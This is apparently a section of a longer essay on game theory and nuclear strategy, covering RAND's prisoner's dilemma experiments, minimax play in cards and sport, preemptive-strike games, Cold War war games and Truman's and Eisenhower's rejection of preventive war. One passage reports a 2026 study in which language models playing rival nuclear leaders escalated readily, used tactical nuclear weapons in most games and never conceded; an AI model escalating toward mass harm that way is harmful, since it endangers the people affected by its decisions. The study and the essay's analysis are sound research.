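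**The small American stockpile** of the late 1940s made an early attack less promising than the inevitability calculation suggests. Korhonen writes that the United States did not then have the forces to make preventive war reliable. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany and had gone on fighting, so the destruction of a few cities might not have made it surrender. If a war begun in 1947 had dragged on across Europe and cost 25 million lives on the American count instead of 10 million, the threshold for attacking would have been 0.5, and even a 5 per cent yearly risk would have been too low to justify an attack. Waiting for more bombs would have strengthened the first strike but also given the Soviet Union time to build its own.

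## Laboratory experiments on how people play these games

To predict behaviour from a payoff table, a theorist has to assume that the players calculate correctly, care only about their own results, and correctly predict what the others will do. Nobody can check these assumptions separately for Truman or Stalin, because nobody knows how either man valued the outcomes. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the rewards in money, repeat the game with many people, and look for the assumption that fails.

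### The hundred-round game at RAND

As soon as Flood and Dresher had devised the prisoner's dilemma in January 1950, they had two people at RAND play it 100 times in a row. According to Truth on the Market's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners’ Dilemma*, the players were the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams. Field reports that Williams pressed for preventive war.

In a round where both cooperated, Alchian earned half a cent and Williams a cent. If both defected, Alchian earned nothing and Williams half a cent. A player who defected while the other cooperated earned more than by cooperating, and the other lost a cent. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect in every round, which over 100 rounds would have given Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that they earned 40 and 65 cents. If both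 had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar.

Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78, according to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. Together with the earnings, these totals imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14. In a story by the economist Barkley Rosser, reprinted by Econlib (2013), Williams tried cooperating first and Alchian was slow to reciprocate. Unhappy that Williams was earning more, Alchian still defected now and then, and Williams, who called him "the stinker" in his log, punished him in the next round. Both cooperated from round 83 to round 98, Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100. If Field is right that Williams wanted a nuclear attack, he did so despite being the first to cooperate in a game for pennies, so how people play in the laboratory may be a poor guide to the strategic advice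 they give.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against Nash's equilibrium. They thought people in such games tend to split the difference. Flood applied the same principle to bargaining over a used car in *Some Experimental Games* (1958).

Nash disagreed in a comment they published with the results. He argued that 100 rounds between the same two people are really one long game, in which a strategy includes reactions to what the other player has done. Constant defection is still the only exact equilibrium. But if each player plans to cooperate until the other defects, and then to defect for the rest of the game, Alchian can gain at most half a cent by departing from this plan, by defecting in the last round. Nash therefore called the plan very nearly an equilibrium, and pointed out that it becomes a true one if the game has no fixed end.

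With Flood and Dresher's payoffs, neither player can expect to gain by departing from the plan if the chance of another round is always at least two thirds. Williams has the stronger temptation to defect, so his payoffs determine this minimum. With a two-thirds chance of another round, he can expect to play three rounds, so cooperating earns him 3 cents on average. Defecting also earns him an average of 3 cents: 2 at once and half a cent in each of the two expected later rounds.

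Nash would have rotated the partners and kept everyone's choices secret until the end, so that each round was a separate game. He was surprised at how much money the two men had failed to collect: "One would have thought them more rational." If he was right that the rounds formed one long game, the experiment mainly tested what the players believed about each other. Two selfish people who calculate well can cooperate for 98 rounds if each expects the other to punish a defection.

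But repetition does not guarantee cooperation. In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) discussed experiments in which people cooperated little even over many rounds, and presented techniques that had produced more cooperation. He attributed the conflicting results mostly to differences in method between economists and psychologists. A cooperation rate from one laboratory is therefore hard to apply to another, and even harder to apply to two governments.

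### Games with several players

In 1952 Nash ran an experiment with Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor and E. D. Nering. The games had several players, who did not know who their opponents were, could make and answer offers only in a few fixed ways, and took home money in proportion to their payoffs. The results gave mixed support to the theories.

The four experimenters recommended that later studies avoid keeping the same players together, for the reason Nash had given Flood and Dresher. They also recommended avoiding symmetrical games, because players in equal positions tended to settle on an obviously fair division instead of competing. Roth takes this to mean that a sense of fairness can outweigh the money on offer, in which case people are playing a different game from the one the experimenter intended. This counts against the assumption of selfish payoffs.

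Milnor was particularly disappointed. *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015) quotes Nash's biography, *A Beautiful Mind*, as saying that Milnor lost interest in mathematical models of social life, although he remained a consultant at RAND for another decade. Milnor later wrote that no simple mathematical theory could give a complete answer, because the players' psychology and the way they interact may be crucial.

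Schelling had another explanation for equal divisions: people choose them because they expect others to do the same. In 1957 he put some imaginary problems to "an unscientific sample of respondents". In one, two people each claim part of $100 without talking, and get what they claimed only if the claims total no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50, but they may have wanted to be fair.

Fairness is less likely to explain their answers to another problem. Three people each hold one of the letters A, B and C, and each writes all three letters in some order. If the three orders match, the person whose letter comes first wins $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Otherwise nobody wins anything. Of the 16 people who held C, 14 wrote ABC, putting themselves last. They evidently expected the others to use alphabetical order. A payoff table leaves out this shared expectation, so a theorist cannot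 predict the result from the table alone.

### Testing minimax play with cards

Players in a zero-sum game have no reason to cooperate, so experiments with such games mainly test calculation and beliefs. In 1987 Barry O'Neill designed a card game for such experiments. Two players each secretly choose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player wins if both choose the joker, or if they choose different cards and neither is a joker. Otherwise the second player wins.

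If the second player chooses the joker with probability q and divides the rest equally among the other cards, the first player wins with probability q by playing the joker and 2(1 − q)/3 by playing any other card. These are equal when q is 0.4. The minimax strategy for both players is to play the joker 40 per cent of the time and each other card 20 per cent, and the first player then wins 40 per cent of the rounds. Attitudes to risk make no difference because there are only two possible results.

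Okano (2008), in *Minimax Play by Teams*, and Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita (2022), in *Using Big Data and Machine Learning to Uncover How Players Choose Mixed Strategies*, later used the same game:

| Experiment | Players | Rounds | Reward for winning a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill | 25 pairs | 105 | 5 cents |
| Okano, individuals | 18 pairs of students | 150 | 50 yen (about 43 cents) |
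| Okano, teams | 18 pairs of two-student teams | 150 | 50 yen for each member |
| Hirasawa and colleagues | 2,589 pairs, recruited through an online course | 30 | None |

As a group, O'Neill's players used the cards and won rounds in almost the proportions minimax predicts, but individual players fit the prediction much less well. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalysed the data and found that people's choices depended on their own earlier choices and, for several players, on their opponent's. Players did not get closer to minimax play with experience. Brown and Rosenthal concluded that the players did not believe their opponents were using minimax strategies, which would give them a reason to look for patterns in their opponents' play.

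But some players also missed simple opportunities. In figures that Walker and Wooders compiled from O'Neill's data for *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, one player won 83 per cent of rounds when playing the joker and 21 per cent when playing other cards, yet played the joker only a third of the time. Errors like this may persist because they often cost nothing. Against an opponent who mixes correctly, every card wins equally often, so a careless player loses money only if the opponent notices and exploits the pattern.

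Hirasawa and colleagues estimated how much an opponent could gain in this way. The second player in their pairs lost 41.9 per cent of the rounds, close to the 40 per cent that minimax play guarantees. They then trained a computer model to predict the first player's next card. A second player who acted on its predictions would have lost only 30.9 per cent, or about nine fewer rounds in every hundred than with minimax play. However, the model did much better than older methods only when it had a very large sample, and the researchers recommend tens of thousands of observations, which is more choices than any government will see a rival leader make.

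Governments also decide in groups, and Okano found that even teams of two play better than individuals. The teams, who could talk before each choice, won about equally often with every card, as the theory requires, but individuals did not. Neither teams nor individuals made each choice independently of earlier ones.

### Tennis and football

Walker and Wooders suspected that students failed these tests because they lacked practice, just as someone can learn the rules of poker in a few minutes and still play badly. They therefore studied ten important matches between leading tennis players, who have had years of practice at being unpredictable.

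A tennis player can serve to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to guess which. If serves to the left win more points, the server should aim there more often until the receiver adjusts. When both players follow minimax, the server wins equally often in either direction. Walker and Wooders made 40 comparisons of these win rates, one for each server on each side of the court. They found a statistically significant difference in only one, when chance alone would have produced about two. (Pete Sampras, serving to Andre Agassi in 1995, won 61 per cent of the points on one side and 85 per cent on the other.) The tennis players changed direction too often for their serves to be random, but they came closer to randomness than O'Neill's card players.

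Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2016), in *Nash at Wimbledon*, repeated the test with nearly 500,000 serves. Men's winning rates fitted the theory very closely. Women's fitted it less well, but much better than those of O'Neill's card players. The authors attribute the difference between men and women to the serve mattering more in men's tennis, where the server wins 64 per cent of points compared with 58 per cent in women's, so a man loses more by guessing badly or serving predictably.

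Penalty kicks in football pose a similar problem for the kicker and the goalkeeper. *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that, across 1,417 kicks, players scored equally often with their different choices and, unlike the tennis players, chose independently from one kick to the next. Gauriot and colleagues object that a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, which the analysis ignores, whereas a tennis player serves to the same person for hours.

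It is unclear whether athletes who play minimax strategies in their own sport can also do so in other games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional footballers played minimax strategies in the laboratory. Gauriot and colleagues recount that other researchers could not reproduce the result, and that Wooders argued the original data did not fit the theory either. The best evidence for minimax play therefore comes from people who have made the same kind of choice thousands of times and found out within seconds whether it worked, which is practice no president has had with nuclear crises.

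### The prisoner's dilemma played once

A selfish player should defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once, whatever he expects the other player to do, so a player who understands the game and still cooperates must care about something besides his own money. Some people do cooperate. Field adds that people also contribute to common funds when they could leave this to others, and send money to partners who are free to keep it.

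Such results count against the assumption that everyone is selfish, but they don't show that people choose irrationally. Suppose two players get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. If a player would feel $3 worth of guilt about defecting against a cooperator, doing so is worth only $2 to her. She then does better to cooperate if she thinks the other player is more than 50% likely to cooperate. For her the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, even though the money payoffs are the same, because the experimenter can't control how she feels about the outcomes.

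Zagare objects that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model of two nuclear powers. If he is right, how often people cooperate in that game cannot explain why deterrence worked. But his objection does not apply to experiments with other games, some of which are closer to the problem the superpowers faced.

### Attacking out of fear

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game in which the only thing a player can gain by attacking is protection from being attacked. In an example with invented amounts, two strangers have $10 each, and either can pay $1 to destroy $6 of the other's money and leave the other unable to attack. If both wait, both keep everything. Attacking leaves a player with $9, and waiting leaves an average of 10 − 6s dollars, where s is the chance that the other attacks. A selfish player should therefore attack only if s is more than 1/6,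 which is Ellsberg's critical risk calculated in dollars.

In Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a significant proportion of the participants attacked. They paid to protect what they had, although they would have earned more by staying passive and had no good reason to expect an attack. They may have calculated correctly, since attacking is the right choice for someone who is convinced that the other player is about to attack. The more likely error is in their beliefs about the other player, a stranger who had just as little to gain from attacking.

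*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a study of 176 participants, found that fear led people to attack, but spite, the desire to hurt others or come out ahead, did not. The two motives can be distinguished when an opponent cannot hit back, because a spiteful player would still attack and a frightened one would have no reason to. The experimenters also sorted participants into groups with no history or shared interests. Participants attacked members of their own group about as often as members of the other, so the fear did not depend on hostility between the groups.

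These results make it harder to accept Field's view that human nature helped to keep the peace. In the prisoner's dilemma, people are kinder than selfish players would be, but in these experiments some attack when they would do better to wait. The experiments support Schelling's concern about surprise attack, and they suggest that frightened people may strike at a lower risk of being attacked than his rational players would. They do not support preventive war, and if anything they count against preparing for one openly.

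Dustin Tingley (2011) tested an argument closer to the one for preventive war. Paid participants bargained over money while their relative strength changed, as in Fearon's model of the commitment problem. The model implies that bargaining should fail more often when the players are more likely to meet again, and the results supported this. A declining player with a long future has more to lose from the other's growing strength. In the earlier example of Fearon's model, the declining state attacks if a unit received next period is worth 0.9 now, but not if it is worth 0.5. In Nash's long game, by contrast, a longer future makes cooperation easier.

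### Small stakes and student subjects

In 1942 the economists W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman complained that people in an artificial experiment cannot know how they would choose in real life. Partly for this reason, experimental economists came to pay subjects according to their results. The amount can matter, since a player who can lose only a nickel may not calculate carefully. In a 1960 study of bargaining over price and quantity, Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker raised the cost of missing the most profitable quantity, and more pairs of bargainers settled close to it.

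Experimenters cannot offer stakes like those of a nuclear war, and it is hard to guess how such stakes would affect people's choices. Leaders might calculate more carefully, or fear might make them attack sooner. In theory the scale makes no difference, since the critical risk in the strike game is 1/6 whether the units are dollars or millions of lives. Experimenters can test whether people follow that rule for a few dollars, but not whether a president would follow it after a warning that missiles were on their way.

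Unlike governments, students also usually decide alone, for themselves, and without staff or intelligence reports. Okano's teams calculated better than individuals, but Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) note in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* that belonging to a group also made people greedier in earlier studies. A cabinet might therefore play more skilfully than a student but also be quicker to exploit a weaker opponent.

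Even a small experiment with students can refute a claim about everyone, such as that people always choose a dominant strategy. But to estimate the chance that Stalin would attack the United States, an adviser in 1950 would have needed evidence about Stalin, not the share of students who attack a stranger for money.

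## War games and simulated nuclear crises

In a political-military war game, officials, officers or other experts play the roles of governments in an invented crisis, often for several days, and argue with colleagues about what to do. The stakes are imaginary, but the players' decisions resemble a president's more closely than do those of students playing for a few dollars in a laboratory.

In a war game, the organisers write a scenario, such as an invasion, and each team decides what its government will do. An umpire, often called the control team, decides the results and invents the next events. Play usually stops when the time runs out. This is not a game in the mathematical sense, because nobody derives a best strategy. Another group might end the same crisis differently, and there would be no proof that either had played it correctly. By contrast, anyone who accepts Haywood's table for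 the Battle of the Bismarck Sea can prove that searching north was Kenney's minimax strategy.

War games with loose rules can raise options that a payoff table omits, because the table contains only those the analyst listed. A book excerpt published by Macmillan describes games in which the umpire rules out impossible actions but otherwise lets the teams do what they think real leaders would do. Its author values such games because they show people things they had not thought about before.

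### Two Cold War games at RAND

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), an article based on RAND's archives, compares rival games about the Cold War that two groups at RAND designed in the mid-1950s. One group, the mathematicians, wanted a game with rules precise enough to test American strategies. Their players ran nineteen countries with simple economies, and could trade, form alliances, organise sabotage or go to war. For one kind of hydrogen-bomb attack, the rules deducted 50 per cent of the target's capital, 30 per cent of its population and 30 per cent of its armed forces. In one session the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player who ran an invented Middle East then occupied both countries.

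RAND's social scientists thought this absurd and designed a role-playing game that relied on the players' knowledge of each country's history and politics. No player used nuclear weapons. W. P. Davison recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to make the decisions, and that the sense of responsibility sometimes exhausted them.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which engaged the players' emotions, and argues that self-interest alone would have produced restraint in both games. But a player who only wants to win has no selfish reason to mind losing 30 per cent of an imaginary population. Opening with hydrogen bombs also seems to have been a bad move, since the Middle East won, so the players may have misjudged the game. The two games had different players and rules, and there were too few sessions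 to isolate the effect of realism. If realism matters, a strategist who works only with payoffs might recommend an attack that he would hesitate to order himself.

### Berlin at Camp David, 1961

Schelling helped develop role-playing crisis games and brought them to senior officials. In August 1961, East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall. Nine days later, Nitze (1961) wrote a secret Pentagon memorandum, *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*, inviting officials to spend a weekend playing out the crisis under the cover of a conference on NATO planning. The proposed participants included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and Carl Kaysen, who that year estimated the casualties of an American first strike.

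A red team and a blue team, each of up to four people, played the Soviet and American governments. At each session, both teams wrote down their next moves and how they would respond to the moves they foresaw from the other side. These plans resembled strategies in game theory, except that a game-theoretic strategy covers every situation that could arise. The control team worked out what would happen if both sides followed their plans, added events that neither side controlled, and gave each side its own intelligence. After four rounds, the teams read each other's documents and discussed what had happened.

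The Hoover Institution's *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961), an archive record, dates the game to 8–11 September and mentions another at Camp David at the end of the month. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's work on war games, reports that the September game involved some conventional fighting but no use of nuclear weapons, that it ended close to where it began, and that both teams thought they had won. If both were right, the crisis cannot have been a zero-sum game.

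The players' reluctance is notable because the design pushed them towards a fight. The scenario was to begin with a military step imminent or under way, and the control team was supposed to speed up events. But if the chance of nuclear war in each game were even, half of those games would still end without it. According to the plan that Nitze circulated, a game like this had too many arbitrary elements to predict outcomes or test policies. The teams were instead to explore what each side could do.

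### Proud Prophet, 1983

Proud Prophet, an American exercise that Schelling helped to design, ended very differently. More than 200 people took part, using real secret war plans. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff played in secret.

In the scenario, the Soviet Union mobilised and then invaded West Germany. On the fifth simulated day, with Soviet troops near Hamburg and the northern part of NATO's line about to collapse, Weinberger authorised eleven small nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team paused and then fired nuclear shells of its own. The two sides used a simulated hotline to explain that their strikes were limited, but neither trusted the messages. Within about a week of the first nuclear shell, the strikes had destroyed London, Paris and every major city in Germany and Poland. They would have killed half a billion people, and radiation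 and starvation would have killed at least as many again.

The players followed the standard American strategy of the time, which relied on keeping a nuclear war limited. The result also counts against an optimistic reading of Schelling's idea that a government can use a shared risk of disaster to make its opponent give way, because neither side gave way in time. But a single exercise cannot show how often a limited nuclear war would stay limited. Americans played the Soviet side, using an American account of Soviet principles. The government released only part of the report on the exercise, in 2012, so later accounts supply much of the story.

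Weinberger was as senior as anyone who played the Berlin game, so senior officials do not always show restraint. He faced the defeat of an army, while the Berlin players faced a dispute over a city. After the exercise, policymakers lost interest in controlled nuclear escalation and gave more attention to conventional forces.

### The reasons senior players gave

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used declassified records to ask why American officials in war games decided against nuclear attacks. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, explains that Pauly searched 26 games held between 1958 and 1972 for the reasons players gave in their own words. Players mentioned deterrence, meaning the fear of retaliation, in 12 games. They doubted that nuclear weapons were militarily necessary in nine and worried about their country's reputation in eight. They gave ethical reasons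 in only three games and mentioned precedent in one.

These results fit Zagare's view of deterrence better than Field's, since fear of retaliation is a selfish reason to wait. The best evidence comes from five games in which deterrence was the only reason players gave. But people often explain their own choices badly, and an official may find it easier to talk about retaliation than about conscience. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* argues that players can make a moral choice without using moral words.

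Ludvik considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In a 1972 game, for example, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in a limited conflict and also feared escalation, but Pauly counted only the fear of escalation. Ludvik also points out that the reader needs to know the scenario, and Pauly's study describes one game only as a "Poland crisis". If Soviet troops were merely suppressing a revolt, as they did in Hungary in 1956, it is hardly surprising that the American team launched nothing.

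The DETEX game is more informative because its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons attractive and less risky to use, yet the American players still did not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attack. Senior players were also much more cautious than the Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s, which is a reason not to assume that presidents would act as students do.

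### Experimental war games

More recently, researchers have repeated the same war game many times while changing one feature. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran one such game with 580 people in 115 teams, mostly of four to six players. More than half of the players were professionals with at least 15 years' experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first crisis, a neighbour of equal strength seized a disputed region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

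The researchers varied whether each side could use a cyberattack to stop the other from launching its nuclear weapons. No team launched a nuclear attack in the first crisis, and 9 per cent of teams did in the second.

| Cyberattacks available | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Only the team could disable the enemy's weapons | 41% | 21% |
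| Each side could disable the other's | 38% | 11% |
| Only the enemy could disable the team's | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side could | 28% | 0% |

The results partly support the earlier calculation of when a first strike is worthwhile. Teams were more willing to attack when they had a better chance of preventing retaliation, though most still refrained. In Schelling's and Ellsberg's models, a government that could lose its weapons also has a reason to use them early, but the teams in that position became more cautious. Some players said they doubted their own weapons would work, so this was not a clean test of the models. Some teams responded to the danger by authorizing junior commanders to launch or by automating the decision, which could make accidental war more likely.

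At most about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the percentages for the separate groups are rough. The teams also had no live opponent and never found out what happened after their decisions.

In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 online games in which players faced live opponents. Each game had three invented countries, two of which had nuclear weapons. Players competed over five rounds for the highest relative score, based on what they built, the resources they gained and how little territory they lost. In about half the games, the nuclear powers had small or specialised nuclear weapons as well as large ones.

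Players used nuclear weapons in an estimated 73 per cent of games, with or without the smaller weapons. Some waited until the last round, when nobody could retaliate, much as Alchian defected near the end of his hundred rounds. Leaving that round out lowers the figure to about 61 per cent without the smaller weapons and 66 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate survey based on similar situations, the smaller weapons did make people significantly more likely to recommend nuclear use, so the result can depend on the method.

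Scoring probably explains much of the gap between 9 per cent and 73 per cent. The experienced teams had no points to win and mostly wanted to restore the previous borders without a nuclear war. The online players competed for relative position, and that kind of scoring was enough to make striking the dominant strategy in the earlier zero-sum table. But the two experiments also differed in their players and scenarios, so the gap does not measure the effect of scoring alone.

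### Language models as players

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, replaced the human players with three large language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models (or two copies of one) acted as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, they chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing each other's choice. After 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to attacks, opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. When the action was the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or a more severe action, they did so 18 per cent of the time. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and none ever chose even a minimal concession.

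The models look reckless compared with the officials in Pauly's records, but the contrast may reflect the scoring of Payne's game as much as any difference between people and machines. No people played the game, and its rules rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. People also used nuclear weapons often in Reddie and Goldblum's competitive game. Payne's results are evidence against the idea that a nuclear threat will make any capable opponent back down. They do not refute a theory of deterrence in which both sides prefer peace to nuclear war, because the models lost territory when they backed down and a nuclear war killed nobody. Every game also began in a crisis, so the 25 per cent figure measures how opponents responded to escalation, not how often nuclear weapons prevent crises.

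### How far to trust a war game

A war game's scenario can largely determine its result. *Politically Unthinkable*, an article on Cold War debates about a Soviet first strike, asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but have not been used in war since 1945, and argues that scenarios should include the political difficulty of using them. Small details may matter too. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) raises the concern that subtle cues like those that influence shoppers could also affect leaders' choices about nuclear weapons.

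Nobody dies in a war game, which could bias the results in either direction. Players may launch weapons more readily because the victims are imaginary, or accept defeat more readily because they will not live under an occupation. Participants have often found the games convincing. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". However, Schneider reports that Camp David players applied lessons from the games to the Cuban crisis, so the games may have resembled the crisis partly because they had influenced it.

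Small samples make it hard to estimate the risk of rare events. Suppose each team in the first crisis that Schneider and her colleagues designed had a 2.5 per cent chance of launching a nuclear attack. All 115 teams would still refrain about one time in twenty, so their restraint does not rule out a risk of that size. Ten real crises with the same risk would carry a 22 per cent chance of at least one nuclear attack. The older archives are harder to use for such estimates because most of the games had different scenarios and players.

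Players also know that others are watching, and officials may want to look responsible to colleagues or tough to a superior. Weinberger took part in secret partly because he worried that fear of exposure and embarrassment would distort the players' decisions.

American players may also be a poor guide to how a Soviet government would act. IDA, a US defence research institute, notes that Warsaw Pact forces crossed the nuclear threshold in every exercise that American intelligence observed between 1961 and 1970. That is weak evidence of Soviet intentions, since armed forces have to include nuclear operations in an exercise to practise them. But it does mean that analysts cannot assume the Soviet side would show the same restraint as an American team.

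The Berlin game, Proud Prophet and the game that Schneider and her colleagues designed all began with a crisis or an attack. Players never had to decide whether to start a war when there was no crisis because the enemy would be stronger later, as von Neumann reportedly recommended. Officials who would not use nuclear weapons in a fight over Berlin would probably have been even less willing to use them when there was no fight, but these games did not test that.

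## What leaders in Washington and Moscow decided

The models treat each country as a single player with clear goals and control of its weapons. The archives describe governments whose generals, ministers and allies disagreed about whether to fight, and whose intelligence was sometimes badly wrong. They also record how presidents responded when advisers proposed starting a nuclear war, something the laboratory experiments and war games did not test.

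### Other advocates of preventive war

Von Neumann's reported wish to attack was not unusual for its time. General Groves, Navy Secretary Matthews and many Air Force officers said similar things in public or on paper. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a strategy designed to win a war rather than deter one. Air planners saw no complete defence against enemy bombers, so destroying the bombers first seemed logical. As one general put it, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." The maxim fits preemption as well as preventive war, so it doesn't show that the general wanted to attack a country that was leaving the United States alone.

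Major General Orvil Anderson was more explicit, telling a reporter in 1950 that he could destroy the Soviet Union's five atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to. He headed the Air War College, where Haywood began comparing game theory with military doctrine.

Some of the press was impatient too. An oral history at Columbia University quotes Life magazine as saying during the Korean War that it wanted a stand against communism today rather than tomorrow, and that yesterday would have been better still. Life was not calling for a nuclear attack, but its wording is close to the joke about one o'clock that it later credited to von Neumann, so the joke may have been a common one.

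*Historical Trends on Preemption* names Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who voiced the logic of preventive nuclear war, but Russell's position needs qualifying. After he spoke in London in November 1948, newspapers reported that he wanted war before the Soviet Union had a bomb. He replied that he had wanted to threaten war so that Moscow would accept international control of atomic energy. For years he denied ever favouring preventive war, then admitted in a 1959 television interview that he had. He explained that he had expected the Russians to give way, but that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

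The case against Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, is weaker. In a 1944 letter to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, he wrote that there could be no peace if two powers had the bomb without a political union between them. He concluded that the world would have to control all uranium deposits, "if necessary by force". That phrase could as easily mean using soldiers to guard mines as bombing cities.

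### How Truman and Eisenhower answered

The Truman administration disowned Matthews's speech within days, and the Air Force suspended Anderson. In a broadcast on 1 September 1950, Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

His advisers had already rejected it in secret. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of strategy from April 1950, compared four courses: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of strength. It shared much of the advocates' forecast, predicting that Soviet atomic strength would grow quickly and warning of a disastrous situation by 1954 if the United States changed nothing. It also conceded that the advocates had "a powerful argument in the light of history". But *NSC 68* recommended the build-up and rejected preventive war, accepting only preemption, an attack to answer a blow "on its way or about to be delivered".

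Truman was less settled in private. In January 1952, frustrated by the Korean armistice talks, he wrote a note to himself that imagined an ultimatum to Moscow and the destruction of Soviet cities, but he never sent such an ultimatum.

Eisenhower considered the question more carefully than he later admitted. In the 1953 letter to Dulles about the cost of deterrence, he wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start the war at the best moment. That summer he had three teams argue for rival policies in Project Solarium. Lay's *Memorandum to the National Security Council* (1953) gave council members summaries to discuss on 30 July. None of the teams proposed starting a war. The most aggressive one wanted to break up the Soviet bloc through political and covert pressure.

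The Air Force kept pressing the issue, and in August 1953 one of its studies warned that the United States would soon be in a position it could not manage militarily and had to decide before then whether to risk general war. The following spring the Joint Chiefs' study group briefed Eisenhower on deliberately bringing on a war. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected that this went against the nation's founding principles.

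When reporters asked about suggestions of preventive war on 11 August 1954, Eisenhower called such a war "an impossibility today" and said he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it (*The President's News Conference*, 1954). He had listened to such a proposal a few months earlier, which is a reason to give more weight to the secret papers than to what presidents told the press.

The secret papers support the same conclusion, though. In December 1954 National Security Council planners drafted a new basic policy, NSC 5440, which ruled out preventive war and "acts intended to provoke war" by the United States and its allies. When the council discussed the draft, Dulles agreed that preventive war was out of the question and warned that trying to detach eastern Europe from Moscow would bring general war. The policy Eisenhower approved in January 1955 kept the rejection of preventive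 war, and a later council report repeated that such a war was unacceptable to the United States and its major allies.

### The reasons they recorded

In 1950 the main military objection to a first strike was that it would not end the war. NSC 68 estimated that atomic bombs could do the Soviet Union great damage but would not make it surrender. Its army could still overrun most or all of Europe and Asia, and the United States would then face a long struggle to win them back. Even McMahon, who hoped that hydrogen bombs would let air power decide a war, told Truman that the United States could not "invade and occupy Russia" with ground forces. In the payoff tables, a successful first strike brings immediate victory. Truman's advisers did not think a strike could achieve that, and without it the loss from a war now is much closer to the loss from a war later.

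By 1954 American leaders also had to worry about retaliation. National Security Council planners believed the Soviet Union could already devastate major American allies and seriously damage the United States. They expected it to be able to strike a crippling blow within about five years. Eisenhower told reporters that a preventive war, if the term meant anything, would be a quick police action to avoid a later cataclysm. If several cities were in ruins and thousands of people were dead or mangled, he said, "that isn't preventive war; that is war".

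A two-player game leaves out Britain and France, whose cities were easier for Soviet bombers to reach than Chicago. According to a published State Department record, Dulles told his colleagues in July 1954 about the choices in a report on continental defence by a Mr Sprague. The United States could build very strong air defences, match Soviet conventional forces or resort to preventive war, but Britain could do none of these. Dulles (1953) had heard the British view directly a few months earlier. Prime Minister Churchill and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, feared that instant use of atomic weapons, even in response to an attack, would be morally repellent to most of the world. They wanted to wait for public opinion to develop. American bombers depended on allied bases, so an attack would have been harder to carry out if the allies opposed it.

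At a meeting of the National Security Council on 25 March 1954, members discussed American aims in a general war. Ridgway and Admiral Robert Carney, the head of the Navy, feared that full use of nuclear weapons would leave the Soviet Union in a chaos unknown in Europe since the Thirty Years War. They could not see how the United States would cope with such a victory or run an occupation, and they wanted to take this into account when choosing targets.

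Eisenhower refused, saying that nothing would matter in such a war except winning and that he would attack wherever it hurt most. He suggested ending the first war aim at the word "victory", which would have cut the reference to the survival of free institutions. He expected every free nation that entered the war, including the United States, to come out of it as a dictatorship. The members were discussing a war that the Soviet Union had forced on the United States, and Eisenhower said that the country would never fight one except in retaliation for a heavy atomic attack. He was willing to fight brutally but not to start the war, and these positions were consistent because he did not believe that such a war could stay limited once it began. But since he expected even victory to produce dictatorship, he could hardly have valued it as the best outcome in the game, as the prisoner's dilemma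 requires.

The moral objection is harder to separate from the others. NSC 68 said that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans. It also said that many people, especially in western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it difficult to build a decent international order afterwards. Eisenhower compared himself to a monk in a Conan Doyle novel who had seven reasons for leaving the church, the first being that it had thrown him out. He said that he too had further reasons, moral and political, but saw no need to list them.

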